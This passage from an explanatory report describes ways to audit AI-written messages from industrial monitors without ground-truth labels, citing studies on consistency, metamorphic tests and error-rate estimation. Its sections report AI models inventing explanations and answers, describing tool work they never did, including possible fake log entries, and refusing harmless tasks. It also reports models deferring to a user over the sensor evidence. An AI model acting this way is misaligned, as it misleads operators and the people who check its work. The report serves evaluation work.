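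Part of the drop from 345 to 126 occurs because the script checks about 20 numbers in a report on the full record, instead of 2, and fails the whole report for one mistake. The zero in the same row is also less serious than it looks, because the short prompt had no instruction to give the action code. With the detailed prompt, the only two failures were outputs that the script couldn't parse. Two other language models did about as well, with 543 and 551 passes, and the script found only one wrong number across all three models.

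Checking only the numbers would have missed most of the invented explanations. When the model received only the wear state and confidence, it wrote 349 readable reports, and 345 of them passed the number check. Yet 228 of the 349 made claims about signal features or trends, which the model had no information about, so at least 224 reports combined correct numbers with invented explanations.

The template never failed, but engineers rated the language model's reports higher. Three engineers, each with more than ten years' experience, rated reports on 100 of the records without knowing how each report was made. For confidence in making a replacement decision, they gave the basic template an average of 2.98 out of 5 and the language model 3.92. An enhanced template, which grouped the evidence and matched its tone to the action code, scored 3.58. Across four such ratings, the enhanced template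 achieved 59% to 77% of the language model's improvement over the basic one. A plant mainly concerned with avoiding wrong numbers could therefore use a good template and lose fairly little of that improvement.

A check must also confirm that each number is in the right place. Suppose vibration fell from 2.7 to 2.1 mm/s, but a monitor reports a rise from 2.1 to 2.7. Both numbers are in the record, so a script that only searches for them would pass the message. Wu and colleagues tested this by swapping numbers in summaries that models had written from a table of results. A check that compared each number with its own cell caught all 30 swaps in each summary, while a check that looked for the number anywhere in the table missed them.

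The script must also allow for legitimate changes. An acceleration of 637.7 m/s² converts to 65.005 g, which would fail an exact comparison with the original 65 g, so Wu and colleagues round converted values to the precision of their source. Totals and differences are harder to check because the correct figure may not appear anywhere in the record. Dubey accepts a figure if it follows from the tool results by arithmetic. The more combinations such a rule allows, the more likely an invented number is to match one by chance.

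In runs where Dubey provoked the agents into inventing input figures, this check caught 6 of 11 cases and raised no false alarms on nine good runs. Recomputing the agent's final total from the tool results worked better for totals and helped catch all 26 failures in a wider set of provoked runs, but it only works where the software specifies which calculation the agent should have done.

### Contradictions between score and severity

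The hypothetical monitor might receive an anomaly score far above its limit and then classify the fault as minor. Checking the answer against a table of permitted severities for each score range is enough to catch this.

*Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (Wang, 2026) found such contradictions in simulated data from aircraft engines that gradually wear out. A small neural network monitored the readings and called a language model when the readings looked risky. A program graded the model's 1,600 diagnoses, giving a quarter of a point for each of four features: at least two numbers in the text, a list of key indicators, a severity that fits the anomaly score, and a stated confidence within a sensible range.

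By this measure, 92.9% of the diagnoses scored at least 0.75. Of the 113 that scored lower, 99 had a severity mismatch, meaning the model called the problem low or medium although the anomaly score was above 2.0. In 97, the text lacked specific readings, and many had both problems. All the outputs parsed correctly, so a format check would not have caught any of these problems.

The true number of mismatches may be higher than 99. Wang writes that a score of 0.75 requires a consistent severity, but any three of the four features are enough. About 615 diagnoses scored exactly 0.75, and some may have lost the other 0.25 because their severity was inconsistent. The grading also requires only two numbers, which need not match the readings, so an invented figure earns full credit. Wang calls 20 cases safety-critical but defines them the same way as the 99 mismatches, so it is unclear what sets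 them apart.

A mismatch between the score and the severity doesn't show which one is wrong. If the score jumped because the engine changed load, "low" may have been the better judgement. Wang's proposal to escalate every mismatch automatically seems sensible when mismatches are rare. If a plant's scores produce many false alarms, its operators would want to know how often the score is wrong before adopting the proposal.

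### Impossible values and combined limits

A model can copy every digit correctly and still get the unit wrong. Wu and colleagues collected 20 sets of fields from their two models. In one set, the model had copied accelerations in m/s² and labelled them g, which made every level 9.81 times too high. The maximum shaking level became 78.5 g instead of 8 g, and the response limit became 637.7 g instead of 65 g. Without any checks, the program would have run normally, and the range of frequencies in which it reduced the shaking unnecessarily would have grown by an estimated 24%.

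One of the physical rules in this project requires the response limit to be between 1 and 20 times the maximum input. That rule alone could not have caught the unit error, because the error scaled both values equally and the ratio stayed at about 8.1. It would catch a misplaced decimal point that turned 65 g into 650 g, because the ratio would be 81, but it would miss swapped digits that turned 65 g into 56 g, because a ratio of 7 is within the allowed range.

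For this reason, Wu and colleagues use six layers of checks, which they call gates. The gates check units, physical plausibility, quotes, agreement between the two models, agreement with the measurement files, and whether the values fall in the range for which the team trained its prediction program. Five of the six gates rejected the unit error. The gates also stopped all 16 errors that the researchers had planted in fields the program uses. Without the gates, the program would have run with all but one of these 17 errors. The evidence is limited because only one of the errors was real and everything came from a single test campaign.

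On the invented monitor, displacement and velocity can be checked against each other. A housing that vibrates at a single frequency *f* with a peak displacement *x* has a peak velocity of 2π*fx*. At 50 Hz, a displacement of 0.02 mm gives 6.3 mm/s. If a message reports 0.02 mm and 0.63 mm/s for that frequency, a reader can tell without inspecting the bearing that at least one of the figures is wrong.

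Other rules combine several sensors. The additive exposure formula, which US workplace rules use for mixtures of substances with similar effects on the body, divides each concentration *C* by its own limit *L* and adds the results:

E = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

When gases have similar effects, their combined exposure is too high if E, the sum of each gas's concentration divided by its limit, is greater than 1. Suppose a detector near the compressor measures one gas at 30 ppm, with a limit of 50 ppm, and another at 10 ppm, with a limit of 20 ppm. Each gas is within its limit, but E = 30/50 + 10/20 = 1.1, so the message "all gases within limits, no action needed" fails the check. Someone has to decide in advance whether the two gases' effects are similar enough for the rule to apply. The check also depends on accurate sensors, because if both read 10% low, E comes to 0.99 and the message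 passes.

Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, used 60 synthetic scenarios and 1,800 calls to test whether five language models would notice combined exposure without a reminder. When a single sensor exceeded its limit, the models scored between 0.975 and 1 for comparing the numbers. When several readings were just below their limits, the models rarely advised caution and scored between 0 and 0.21 for recognising the hazard.

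The exact scores deserve little weight. Iqbal calls the hazard scores lower bounds, because the grading gave too little credit to models that stated a verdict and its justification in separate sentences. The expected answers are also open to question, because one scenario combines carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide, fine particles and organic vapours, which don't all harm the body in the same way. Iqbal recommends that an industrial hygienist review the benchmark. Current models may do better than the five older ones in the test. Either way, a plant can use a few lines of code to compute the sum and compare it with the message.

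### Bad data and checks that never ran

A rule against firm verdicts on bad data might forbid the invented monitor to report "normal" in any of these cases:

- the latest reading is more than ten minutes old
- more than 5% of the samples are missing
- the sensor status is anything other than "good"
- the signal is completely flat or stuck at the top of the sensor's range

In each case the model should abstain.

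Such a rule works only if the time and quality of each reading are kept through all the processing before the model. In *Industrial Tokenization for LLM-Based Health Intelligence*, Li, Yuan and Wang (2026) propose a format that would help, in which each monitoring program passes its result to the language model as structured text that includes the source, period covered, operating conditions, quality or confidence, and origin of the result. So far the format is a concept with a first version for vibration diagnosis, and it is not evidence that models take the quality information into account.

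Measurements of this failure in industrial instruments are hard to find. The closest evidence so far comes from Shen and colleagues, who found that some models gave confident readings of gauges that nobody could have read. Dubey tested a related check on the data that tools return to an agent, which flags any result whose form the tool could not have produced. It flagged none of the 1,825 healthy runs and 46% of the runs in which Dubey had planted corrupted content. It presumably missed many of the others because the corrupted content still had a valid form. It would also miss a vibration reading that is wrong but looks normal.

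Models can also describe work that never happened. If the hypothetical monitor writes that it compared today's spectrum with the one from the last overhaul, the log should contain a request for the older spectrum. The log has to come from the software that runs the tools, because a model can write a convincing false log entry.

The nearest tested example is Dubey's check that an agent made every tool call its task required. In one set of runs, recomputing the totals caught 60% of failures. Adding the check on required calls raised this to 96%, with no false alarms in 63 correct runs. In 120 later runs with the same checks, the figures were 54% and 93%, again with no false alarms. The tasks were artificial, and a program could work out which calls they required, so an instrument that gives open-ended advice would probably benefit less. A log entry also shows only that the call ran, not that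 the model used the result, even if the software withholds the message until the call has run.

### Good messages that fail

Rules sometimes reject correct answers. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the software deleted 61 values because their quotes failed the check, and 53 of those values were right. The models had often shortened a quote or left out the part containing the value. Deleting a value replaces a possible hidden error with a visible gap, which may be acceptable before a satellite test but would be much less acceptable in a control room. If a check wrongly rejected 1% of the invented monitor's messages, it would add about 100 rejections a month, as many as the monitor's false alarms.

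Some of the rejected messages might be among the 16 true alarms, so the software must not discard them. It could show the operator the raw alarm flag instead. The auditor should count rejected alarms separately from rejected "normal" messages, and read a sample of each to find out whether the model or the rule was at fault.

Another option is to ask the model again. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to an earlier step and let the agent continue. A plain retry fixed 16% of them, since answers vary from run to run. Telling the agent only which check it had failed fixed 45%, and adding the recomputed values fixed 36%, so including the values brought no clear benefit. A plant that retries in this way should also keep the first answer. Otherwise the auditor sees only messages that eventually passed, and the model looks more reliable than it is.

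### Why a message can pass every check and still be wrong

Chen and colleagues also ran their system on 146 records from a NASA milling dataset, in which microscope measurements gave the true wear of each tool. All 146 reports passed every check, but 25 of them (17%) gave the wrong wear state because the language model had accurately repeated the classifier's mistake. In one of these reports, all the most influential signal features supported the wrong classification.

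The system marked most of these errors for human review, using a separate flag for results where the classifier's confidence is below 0.85. The flag marked 24 of the 25 wrong reports, but also 21 correct ones. On the main dataset, where a second classifier could also raise the flag, the system flagged 9 of 10 errors. In the remaining case, it confidently classified a tool with normal wear as severely worn. The flag is useful, but it depends on the classifier having low confidence when it is wrong, and Chen and colleagues have not yet calibrated the threshold.

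The classifier's macro F1 fell from about 98% to 56% on tools that were missing from its training data. Macro F1 is an average over the three wear states that penalises both missed and false classifications. The drop may be because the classifier relied heavily on the average level of the accelerometer signal, which mainly reflects sensor offset and slow drift. Chen and colleagues suspect that it may partly have learned how long a tool had been cutting.

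They add that this weakness does not affect their evaluation of the reports, because the language model works from the evidence record however accurate the classifier is. That is true, but it means the script might pass nearly every report on a new tool even if many of them gave the wrong wear state. The engineers' ratings do not show whether the wear state was right either, because the engineers did not know the true state and could have given a high score to a clear report of a wrong classification.

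An auditor can't convert the share of messages that fail the checks into an error rate either. A failed check shows something is wrong with the message, but the verdict may still be right, as in the earlier example of the loose cable. The messages that pass contain an unknown number of plausible errors. If one model fails the checks on 2% of its messages and another on 0.1%, the auditor can tell that the second writes cleaner messages, but not whether it misses fewer faults.

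Suppose a technician accidentally swaps the sensor cables of two identical compressors, A and B. Every message about A now describes B, and the reverse. The messages still look correct because the readings are recent, the sensors are healthy, the units are right, the numbers match the record, the severity fits the score, nothing is missing, and every check is logged as run. If a bearing in A starts to fail, the messages about A stay normal while those about B report the fault, so the crew inspects B and finds nothing wrong. No rule that compares the messages with their evidence records would reveal the swap, but the crew could discover it by tapping the sensor on A and watching which machine's reading jumps.

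## What do repeated runs and altered inputs reveal?

A plausible error agrees with its evidence record, so nobody can spot it by reading one message. Repeating the run or altering the record can reveal errors without an independent label. If ten runs on the same record give four diagnoses that exclude one another, at least three of the diagnoses are wrong, whatever the state of the machine. An auditor can also change the record in a way that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as converting the vibration reading to inches per second. If the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong.

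### Asking the same question several times

A consistency test on one record has four steps:

1. Run the model several times on the same evidence record.
2. Group the answers by meaning, so that "early bearing wear" and "the bearing is starting to wear" count as the same answer.
3. Measure how widely the answers spread over the groups.
4. Give the most common answer if the spread is below a threshold, and abstain if it is above.

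A model's temperature controls how much chance enters its choice of each word. At zero, repeated runs nearly always give the same answer. If an instrument runs at zero, the auditor has to raise the temperature for the test, and so tests a slightly different configuration from the one in service.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, is one way to measure the spread. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, then

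H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Suppose the invented compressor monitor runs ten times on one record and reports bearing wear seven times, "normal" twice and a loose mounting once. The entropy of these answers is 1.16 bits, on a scale from zero if all ten agree to 3.32 if all ten differ. If the monitor is set to abstain above 0.8 bits, it would abstain here. It would also abstain if the runs split seven to three between two answers (0.88 bits), but it would answer if they split eight to two (0.72 bits).

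Answers need to be grouped by meaning because a model can phrase one diagnosis in ten ways, and comparing the wording would count them as ten answers. If the instrument has a fixed verdict field, software can compare the fields directly, but free-text advice still needs grouping. Software can measure the spread of answers without labels, but choosing a sensible threshold requires them, because someone has to find out how often the model is wrong at each level of spread.

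### An audit of a deployed model

More recently, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the small language model (about 3 billion parameters) that Apple lets app developers use on its devices. Its answers, like an instrument's messages, typically reach the user without any further check, and the device's battery limits how often it can run. However, Apple's devices are not industrial instruments, and none of the audit's questions concerned machines.

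| Task | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | 2,900 | 67.9% of answers were wrong but stated with high confidence |
| Questions with a false premise, such as one about something that doesn't exist | 110 | The model confidently invented an answer to 69.1% |
| Similar questions that had an answer | 150 | It declined 0.7% |
| Harmless texts to summarise | 310 | It refused 18.4% |

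High confidence means that the model rated its own confidence at 80 or more out of 100. On the general-knowledge questions, its average rating was 98.8 whether it was right or wrong. Pandey and colleagues used AUROC, the same measure as the ROC-AUC in the study of well readings, to measure how well these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. The ratings scored 0.47, no better than guessing.

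The researchers then looked for a better warning sign on two tasks, general-knowledge questions and arithmetic word problems.

| Signal | AUROC, general knowledge | AUROC, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hedging compared with checking in the model's reasoning | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Both of these combined | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Length of the response | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.75 | 0.79 |

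No signal from a single run exceeded 0.68. At that level, a wrong answer looks more trustworthy than a right one in about a third of comparisons. Length probably helped with arithmetic because the model wrote more when a problem was hard, but it was useless on questions of fact. A classifier using 15 features visible to a reader, such as readability and hedging, reached only 0.55 to 0.57. An operator probably can't do much better by reading a message carefully, at least with a model like this one.

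Agreement among five samples was clearly better, so the researchers built a wrapper that runs the model five times and abstains when the answers disagree too much. On 76 of the false-premise questions, the wrapper declined to answer 97.4% and cut confident inventions from 75.0% to 2.6%. However, every question in this set deserved a refusal, so a program that refused everything would have scored even better.

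The result on 103 general-knowledge questions is more informative, because those questions have answers. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 44 | 59 | 0 |
| Five runs, abstaining on disagreement | 24 | 5 | 74 |

The wrapper's answers were right 83% of the time, compared with 43% for a single run. But it answered only 28% of the questions, so the number of right answers fell by nearly half. If the invented monitor abstained at that rate, about 7,200 of its 10,000 monthly messages would have no verdict. A plant would need either an easier task or a looser threshold, which would let more errors through.

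Generating five samples also takes five times as much computing as generating one. For the invented monitor, that means 50,000 runs a month, or roughly 70 an hour, which a plant server could handle but a battery-powered sensor might not. Pandey and colleagues suggest using the wrapper only where the stakes are high. For an instrument, that should include a share of the "normal" messages, because any missed faults are among them.

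In the audit, the researchers tested the version that developers can ship, not the specialised version for which Apple publishes results. A plant should likewise test its model with the prompt and settings in service. Future audits should also record the software build, because these researchers did not, and nobody can say exactly which version their figures describe.

### When every run gives the same wrong answer

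Repeated sampling reveals errors that vary from run to run, but not errors that come from the record, because every run uses the same record. In the tool-wear study by Chen and colleagues, for example, five samples of a wrong report would probably all have repeated the classifier's mistake. A different language model given the same record would have the same problem.

*When Derived Measurements Mislead* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of error in medical monitoring. A sensor on the skin measures the pulse with light, software labels the heart rhythm regular or irregular, and a language model receives only the label. The researchers also had an electrocardiogram (ECG) from the same minutes, a more reliable reference for heart rhythm, but didn't show it to the model. Their test set had 2,552 recordings in which the pulse looked regular and the ECG gave a clear result. In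 401 of them, or 16%, the ECG showed an irregular rhythm. A model that accepted every "regular" label would be perfectly consistent but wrong about those 401 recordings.

The figure depends on how the researchers chose their recordings, so it does not measure how often such errors occur in hospitals, let alone in plants. But the arrangement closely resembles that of the invented monitor, whose model receives a computed vibration level and cannot inspect the original signal. If a loose mounting dampens the vibration, all ten runs will classify the bearing as healthy. Low spread therefore shows that the model gives consistent answers from the record, which may itself be wrong.

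### Changing the record on purpose

A metamorphic test changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output changes or stays the same as it should. Software testers use these tests when they have no independent way to check an answer, because it can be easier to state how two answers should be related than to state the right answer to either. The table gives examples for the invented monitor.

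| Change to the record | Required result | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 mm/s becomes 0.28 in/s | Same verdict | "Severe" becomes "normal" |
| The channels appear in a different order | Same verdict | The diagnosis follows whichever channel comes first |
| Vibration rises and nothing else changes | Severity stays the same or rises | "Moderate" becomes "minor" |
| "Above the limit" becomes "below the limit" | Different advice | The model still recommends a new bearing |
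| Sensor status changes from "good" to "bad" | The model abstains | The verdict stays "normal" |
| A maintenance note gains an unsupported remark that the bearing is fine | Same verdict, with the disagreement reported | The alarm disappears |

A failure shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one. The auditor should also run the unaltered record twice, as Kim did in the chemical-plant experiment.

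The tests need to include changes that should alter the output, because the program that always prints "normal" would pass a suite of only harmless changes. It would keep its verdict when the units or the order of the channels changed, and it would never lower the severity when vibration rose. It would fail only when the auditor reversed the condition, marked the sensor as bad or looked for a report of the disagreement.

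Guo and colleagues use a good test of whether a model uses a particular piece of evidence. After the model makes a mistake, they give it a note on how reliable the pulse reading is, taken from either the same patient or a different one. If the model corrects itself equally often in both cases, it is reacting to the presence of a caveat and not to its content. An auditor of the invented monitor could do the same by swapping the sensor-health notes of two compressors, one with a good sensor and one with a bad one.

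### Rewording and reversing maintenance rules

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) made several such changes to questions about building equipment. The study started with 118 rules that engineers had written for monitoring air handlers, chillers, boilers and other machines. Each rule lists sensor conditions and the causes or faults for a technician to consider when they occur. Software turned the rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions, and 29 language models answered them. One question describes a chiller that is switched off but has drawn more than 5 kW for three hours, and the correct answer is that its oil heater may be on.

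This task is close to the invented monitor's job, because the model receives a rule that has fired and has to identify what may be wrong. But the task provides a list of options, which a real monitor would not have, and its correct answers come from the people who wrote the rules, not from anyone who opened the machines.

In one test, on a harder set with ten options per question, the researchers shuffled the conditions and options, relabelled the options and replaced the question with an equivalent one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.7% before the changes and 59.9% after them, but it answered only 48.0% of the questions correctly both times. It answered about 11% correctly only before the changes and another 12% only after them. These two groups nearly cancelled out, so the overall scores don't show how many answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the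 best of the ten models in this test, was right both times on 51.5% of the questions.

For two smaller models, the published share of questions answered correctly both before and after the changes is higher than the share answered correctly after them. That is impossible if the table's labels are correct, so these figures need some caution. The question-by-question comparison is still worth copying, because a plant that compares only total accuracy before and after rewording a prompt could miss that a quarter of the verdicts have changed.

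Rewriting the conditions as ordinary sentences lowered accuracy by an average of 4.2 points across 17 models, with effects ranging from a loss of 9.6 points to a gain of 1.7. De Silva and colleagues conclude that models rely on the symbolic form of the rules. That may be right, but another language model wrote most of the new sentences, and some of the loss could come from rewrites that changed the meaning. An auditor who uses a model to paraphrase test records should check a sample of the paraphrases for changes in meaning.

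One test reversed the comparisons in each rule, changing "more than" to "less than", and added the option "None of the above", which was the correct answer to every reversed question. For the chiller, the reversed conditions describe a machine that is off and draws less than 5 kW, which gives no reason to suspect the oil heater.

| | Kept the original answer | Chose "None of the above" | Chose another option |
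|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.4% | 20.7% | 15.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 50.2% | 15.5% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Small | 48.8% | 16.6% | 34.6% |

When the researchers extended the test to eight models, none chose "None of the above" more than 24.0% of the time. They conclude that models treat rules "more as templates to recognize than as conditions to evaluate". The table gives only weak support to their suggestion that more capable models may be more confidently wrong. They base it on Claude Opus 4.6 keeping the original answer most often, but it also gave the correct answer most often. The Mistral models kept the original answer less often mainly because they chose other wrong options.

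The wording of the questions may explain part of the failure. Many ask for the most likely cause of the asset's condition, which implies that something is wrong, much like the false-premise questions in the audit of Apple's model. Reversing every comparison can also produce odd combinations. If a rule about a heating valve applies only when it is cold outside, the reversed version changes the outdoor temperature as well as the fault. De Silva and colleagues checked the reversed questions by hand, but a cleaner test would reverse one condition at a time. Even so, recommending the same repair for opposite readings is a serious problem in an instrument, and prompting the invented monitor to "explain the fault" could cause the same behaviour on a healthy machine.

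DiagnosticIQ also shows that an auditor can easily overestimate the evidence by counting related questions as independent. De Silva and colleagues generated 5,180 of its questions by combining each rule's conditions with different sets of options, which gave about 44 questions per rule. Models tended to get most questions about a rule right or most of them wrong, so they estimate that the 5,180 questions carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. Similarly, an auditor who makes 100 variants of each of 20 compressor records has 2,000 tests, but the result may be hardly more precise than one from the 20 original records.

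### When a person contradicts the sensor

The last row of the compressor table concerns a remark that contradicts the readings. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) tested such conflicts with four open models of 4 to 35 billion parameters. In each of 252 cases, sensor data supported the correct one of four answers and a statement from the user supported a wrong one. For example, motion data from a wearable device might indicate walking while the user claims to be sitting at a desk.

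| Form of the sensor data | Followed the sensor | Followed the user |
|---|---|---|
| Raw motion features, such as a mean acceleration of 0.2801 | 0–1.6% | 90–100% |
| Event logs from a smart home | 8–38% | 63–92% |
| Health readings with labels and normal values | 5–55% | 0–15% |

The ranges cover the four models. In the remaining cases, a model gave an answer that neither source supported. The largest model did no better than the smallest on the motion data.

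The models seem to have been unable to read the measurement, although Zhang and colleagues' term for this result, authority inversion, suggests that they preferred a person's word to it. When two of the models saw sensor data without a user's statement, their accuracy was only 29% to 41%, and guessing among four options gives 25%. The researchers mainly blame the format of the data. The health readings support that explanation, because the models rarely followed the user there. The researchers' proposed correction, which weakens the statement's influence inside the network, raised accuracy on the motion data from zero to between 22% and 28%, which is no better than guessing.

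This evidence may not apply directly to a plant. The researchers generated the sensor data from statistical distributions and wrote the user's statements from templates, and larger current models may read numbers better. The invented monitor's record, with its alarm flag and trend, is also more like the health readings than the raw motion features. But a plant can use the study's design and run each case with the sensor data alone, with the remark alone and with both. If the model fails on the sensor data alone, the plant should improve the format of the record, perhaps by adding units and normal values. If it fails only when the remark is added, the problem is how it weighs the two sources.

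An operator who contradicts a sensor is sometimes right. Someone standing next to the compressor may hear a knock that a badly mounted accelerometer barely registers. The test for the invented monitor should therefore require the message to report the disagreement rather than simply treat the sensor as correct.

### When the test itself is wrong

The rules behind metamorphic tests can also fail on a real machine, even the rule that converting units should not change the verdict. If the alarm limit is 7.1 mm/s, which rounds to 0.28 in/s, a reading of 0.28 in/s is at the limit, but the same reading converted to 7.112 mm/s is just above it. A model that changes its verdict may be applying the limit correctly. The auditor can avoid this by choosing readings well away from any limit.

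Reordering the channels is harmless only if each one is labeled. If the prompt identifies the sensors by position, with the drive end first, changing the order makes the prompt describe a different machine.

The rule that higher vibration must not lower the severity has more exceptions. It holds only when everything else stays the same, which is rare in a plant. A compressor may vibrate strongly for a few seconds during start-up as it passes through a resonance, but the same level would be alarming at steady speed. So if the auditor compares two real records instead of editing one number, the record with more vibration may deserve the lower severity. If a test raises the reading from 7.1 to 710 mm/s, the model should probably report a possible sensor fault, not a hundredfold increase in wear. A damaged bearing can also become quieter for a while as the sharp edges of the damage wear smooth,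 so a fall in vibration does not always mean that the machine has improved.

Reversing a condition doesn't always call for different advice either. A discharge temperature far above normal and one far below it may both be good reasons to check the temperature sensor.

Before anyone runs the tests, an engineer who knows the compressor should therefore write down the conditions under which each rule holds. When a test fails, that engineer should look at the pair of records before the auditor counts the failure as a model error. The plant can rerun the approved pairs whenever someone changes the model or its prompt.

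## Can a second model or other imperfect source replace the missing label?

Ten runs of the invented compressor monitor use the same model and the same evidence record, so they often make the same mistakes. A plant could instead consult another source, such as a second language model, an oil analysis or a technician. Each of these can also be wrong, but comparing two sources can sometimes show how often each one is wrong, provided that they make mistakes for different reasons.

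Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of the monitor's wrong messages. If their misses are independent, both overlook only 1% of the wrong messages (0.10 × 0.10). If they miss exactly the same messages, both overlook 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. Most real pairs probably fall in between. If *m* is the share that each one misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m² + r × m(1 − m)

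A correlation of only 0.3 raises the joint misses from 1% to 3.7%.

When several checkers make the same mistake for the same reason, they have a common-mode error, and their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct. The drifted gauge in the IBM example would cause such an error.

*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in a medical example. One language model plays an anaesthetist and lists a patient's risks before surgery. Other models play specialists and write their own lists from the same patient record, and a judge model scores the agreement between the lists from 0 to 100. One important risk is past treatment with bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave the lungs vulnerable to high oxygen levels years later.

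If the anaesthetist model omits a critical risk, the judge must give it at most 0.4 for critical items, which make up 30% of the total. It could still score 82 with full marks for everything else, so the design also caps the total at 69 after a major omission and sends the case to a person. But this safeguard works only if a specialist model listed the risk. If both models omit the bleomycin, their lists agree and the score can be high. Clegg and colleagues also object that the judge's prompt tells it to "penalise" inaccuracies without defining by how much. They give no error rates, so the example shows how such a design can fail but not how often.

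### Estimating error rates when nobody knows the truth

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two medical tests without knowing who has the disease. Doctors give both tests to the same people, in two populations where the disease is more common in one than the other. The six unknowns are the false-positive and false-negative rates of each test and the prevalence in each population.

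In each population, the results fall into four groups (both tests positive, only the first, only the second, and neither). The four shares add up to 1, so each population supplies three independent proportions, and two populations supply six. Each proportion gives an equation. For example, if *p* is the prevalence, *a* a false-positive rate and *b* a false-negative rate,

share positive on both tests = p(1 − b₁)(1 − b₂) + (1 − p)a₁a₂

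The first term counts sick people whom both tests detect, and the second counts healthy people whom both tests wrongly flag.

Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test.

| | Both positive | Only Mantoux positive | Only Tine positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district (555 people) | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
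| Sanatorium (1,322 people) | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

From these counts alone, they estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%, and that 2.7% of the first population and 71.7% of the second had the disease. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%. The estimates agree well with these rates, although the 362 patients came from the same sanatorium study that supplied the second population.

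The method depends on what *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) calls the Hui–Walter paradigm. Each test must have the same error rates in both populations, and the tests must be conditionally independent. Among people with the disease, a miss by one test must not change the chance of a miss by the other, and the same must be true of false alarms among healthy people. The analyst must also assume that the tests are better than chance, because the equations have a second solution in which the sick and the healthy are swapped.

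Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is less convincing in their own example, because both tests look for a skin reaction and might both miss a patient whose immune system reacts weakly.

For the invented monitor, the two tests could be the model's verdict and a particle counter in the oil, and the two populations could be recently overhauled compressors and overdue ones. The counter works on a different principle, so it is at least plausible that its errors are independent of the model's. It is more doubtful that error rates are equal in both populations, because sensors on the overdue compressors may have looser mountings. Faults are also rare, at 20 a month, whereas the tuberculosis data included roughly 960 sick people.

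Using two language models that read the same record would be much worse. Suppose each model misses 20% of faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy machines. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same fault 4% of the time, but suppose a shared weakness raises this to 10%. Even with unlimited data, the method would estimate that each model misses only 12% of faults and that both miss the same fault 1.4% of the time. The auditor would get no warning, because the method's six unknowns can reproduce the six observed proportions exactly.

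The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, handles several raters and questions with more than two answers. It starts from a rough consensus, such as the majority vote on each message, and uses it to estimate how often each rater is wrong. It then recalculates the consensus, giving more weight to the reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. In its usual form it also assumes conditional independence, so if three language models read the same drifted gauge and a particle counter disagrees with them, the method will probably rate the counter as the unreliable one.

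Walter and Irwig warn that treating one source as the truth, for instance by assuming that a senior clinician is always right, biases the estimated error rates of all the others. The bias can be large when faults are rare. Suppose an oil analysis detects all 20 faults in 10,000 cases but also wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones, which makes about 120 "faults" in total. A perfect monitor would report only the 20 real ones, so its sensitivity would appear to be 17%. The bias can also make a monitor look better than it is, as Umemneku Chikere (2020) notes in *A Comparison of Methods to Assess Diagnostic Performance*. This would happen if the monitor made the same mistakes as the oil analysis.

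### Correcting a judge's flag rate

The problem is easier if the auditor already knows how often a judge model errs. Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity to wrong messages and 97% specificity flags 5% of the invented monitor's messages. A correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 then gives the true share of wrong messages:

true share = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) ≈ 2.6%

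In 10,000 messages, about 260 would be wrong, and the judge would flag 208 of them. It would also flag 292 of the 9,740 correct messages, so most of its 500 flags would be false.

The result depends heavily on the specificity:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated share of wrong messages |
|---|---|
| 94% | −1.4% (impossible) |
| 95% | 0% |
| 96% | 1.3% |
| 97% | 2.6% |
| 98% | 3.8% |
| 99% | 5.1% |

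Sensitivity matters much less. Raising it from 70% to 90%, with specificity at 97%, lowers the estimate only from 3.0% to 2.3%. An auditor therefore needs to test the judge on many correct messages to measure specificity precisely. If the judge wrongly flags 6 of 200 correct messages, its measured specificity is 97%, but the 95% interval runs from about 93.6% to 98.6%. The estimated share of wrong messages could be anything from zero to 4.6%, even if the auditor knew the sensitivity exactly.

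When errors are planted in messages to measure a judge, the records of those errors can easily be mistaken for the judge's output. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Four Ledgers, Not One Score*, audited a private project that turned synthetic spoken care reports in Japanese into written notes. Software had planted 69 errors in 47 notes. Human reviewers checked 22 of the notes, confirmed 22 planted errors, rejected 9 and added 79 others that they had found. Standard scoring code would turn these counts into 0.710 and 0.218, which look like a judge's precision (the share of its flags that are right) and recall (another name for sensitivity). But the records contained no judge output for these cases, because the project had stored the planted errors under a name meant for a judge's results.

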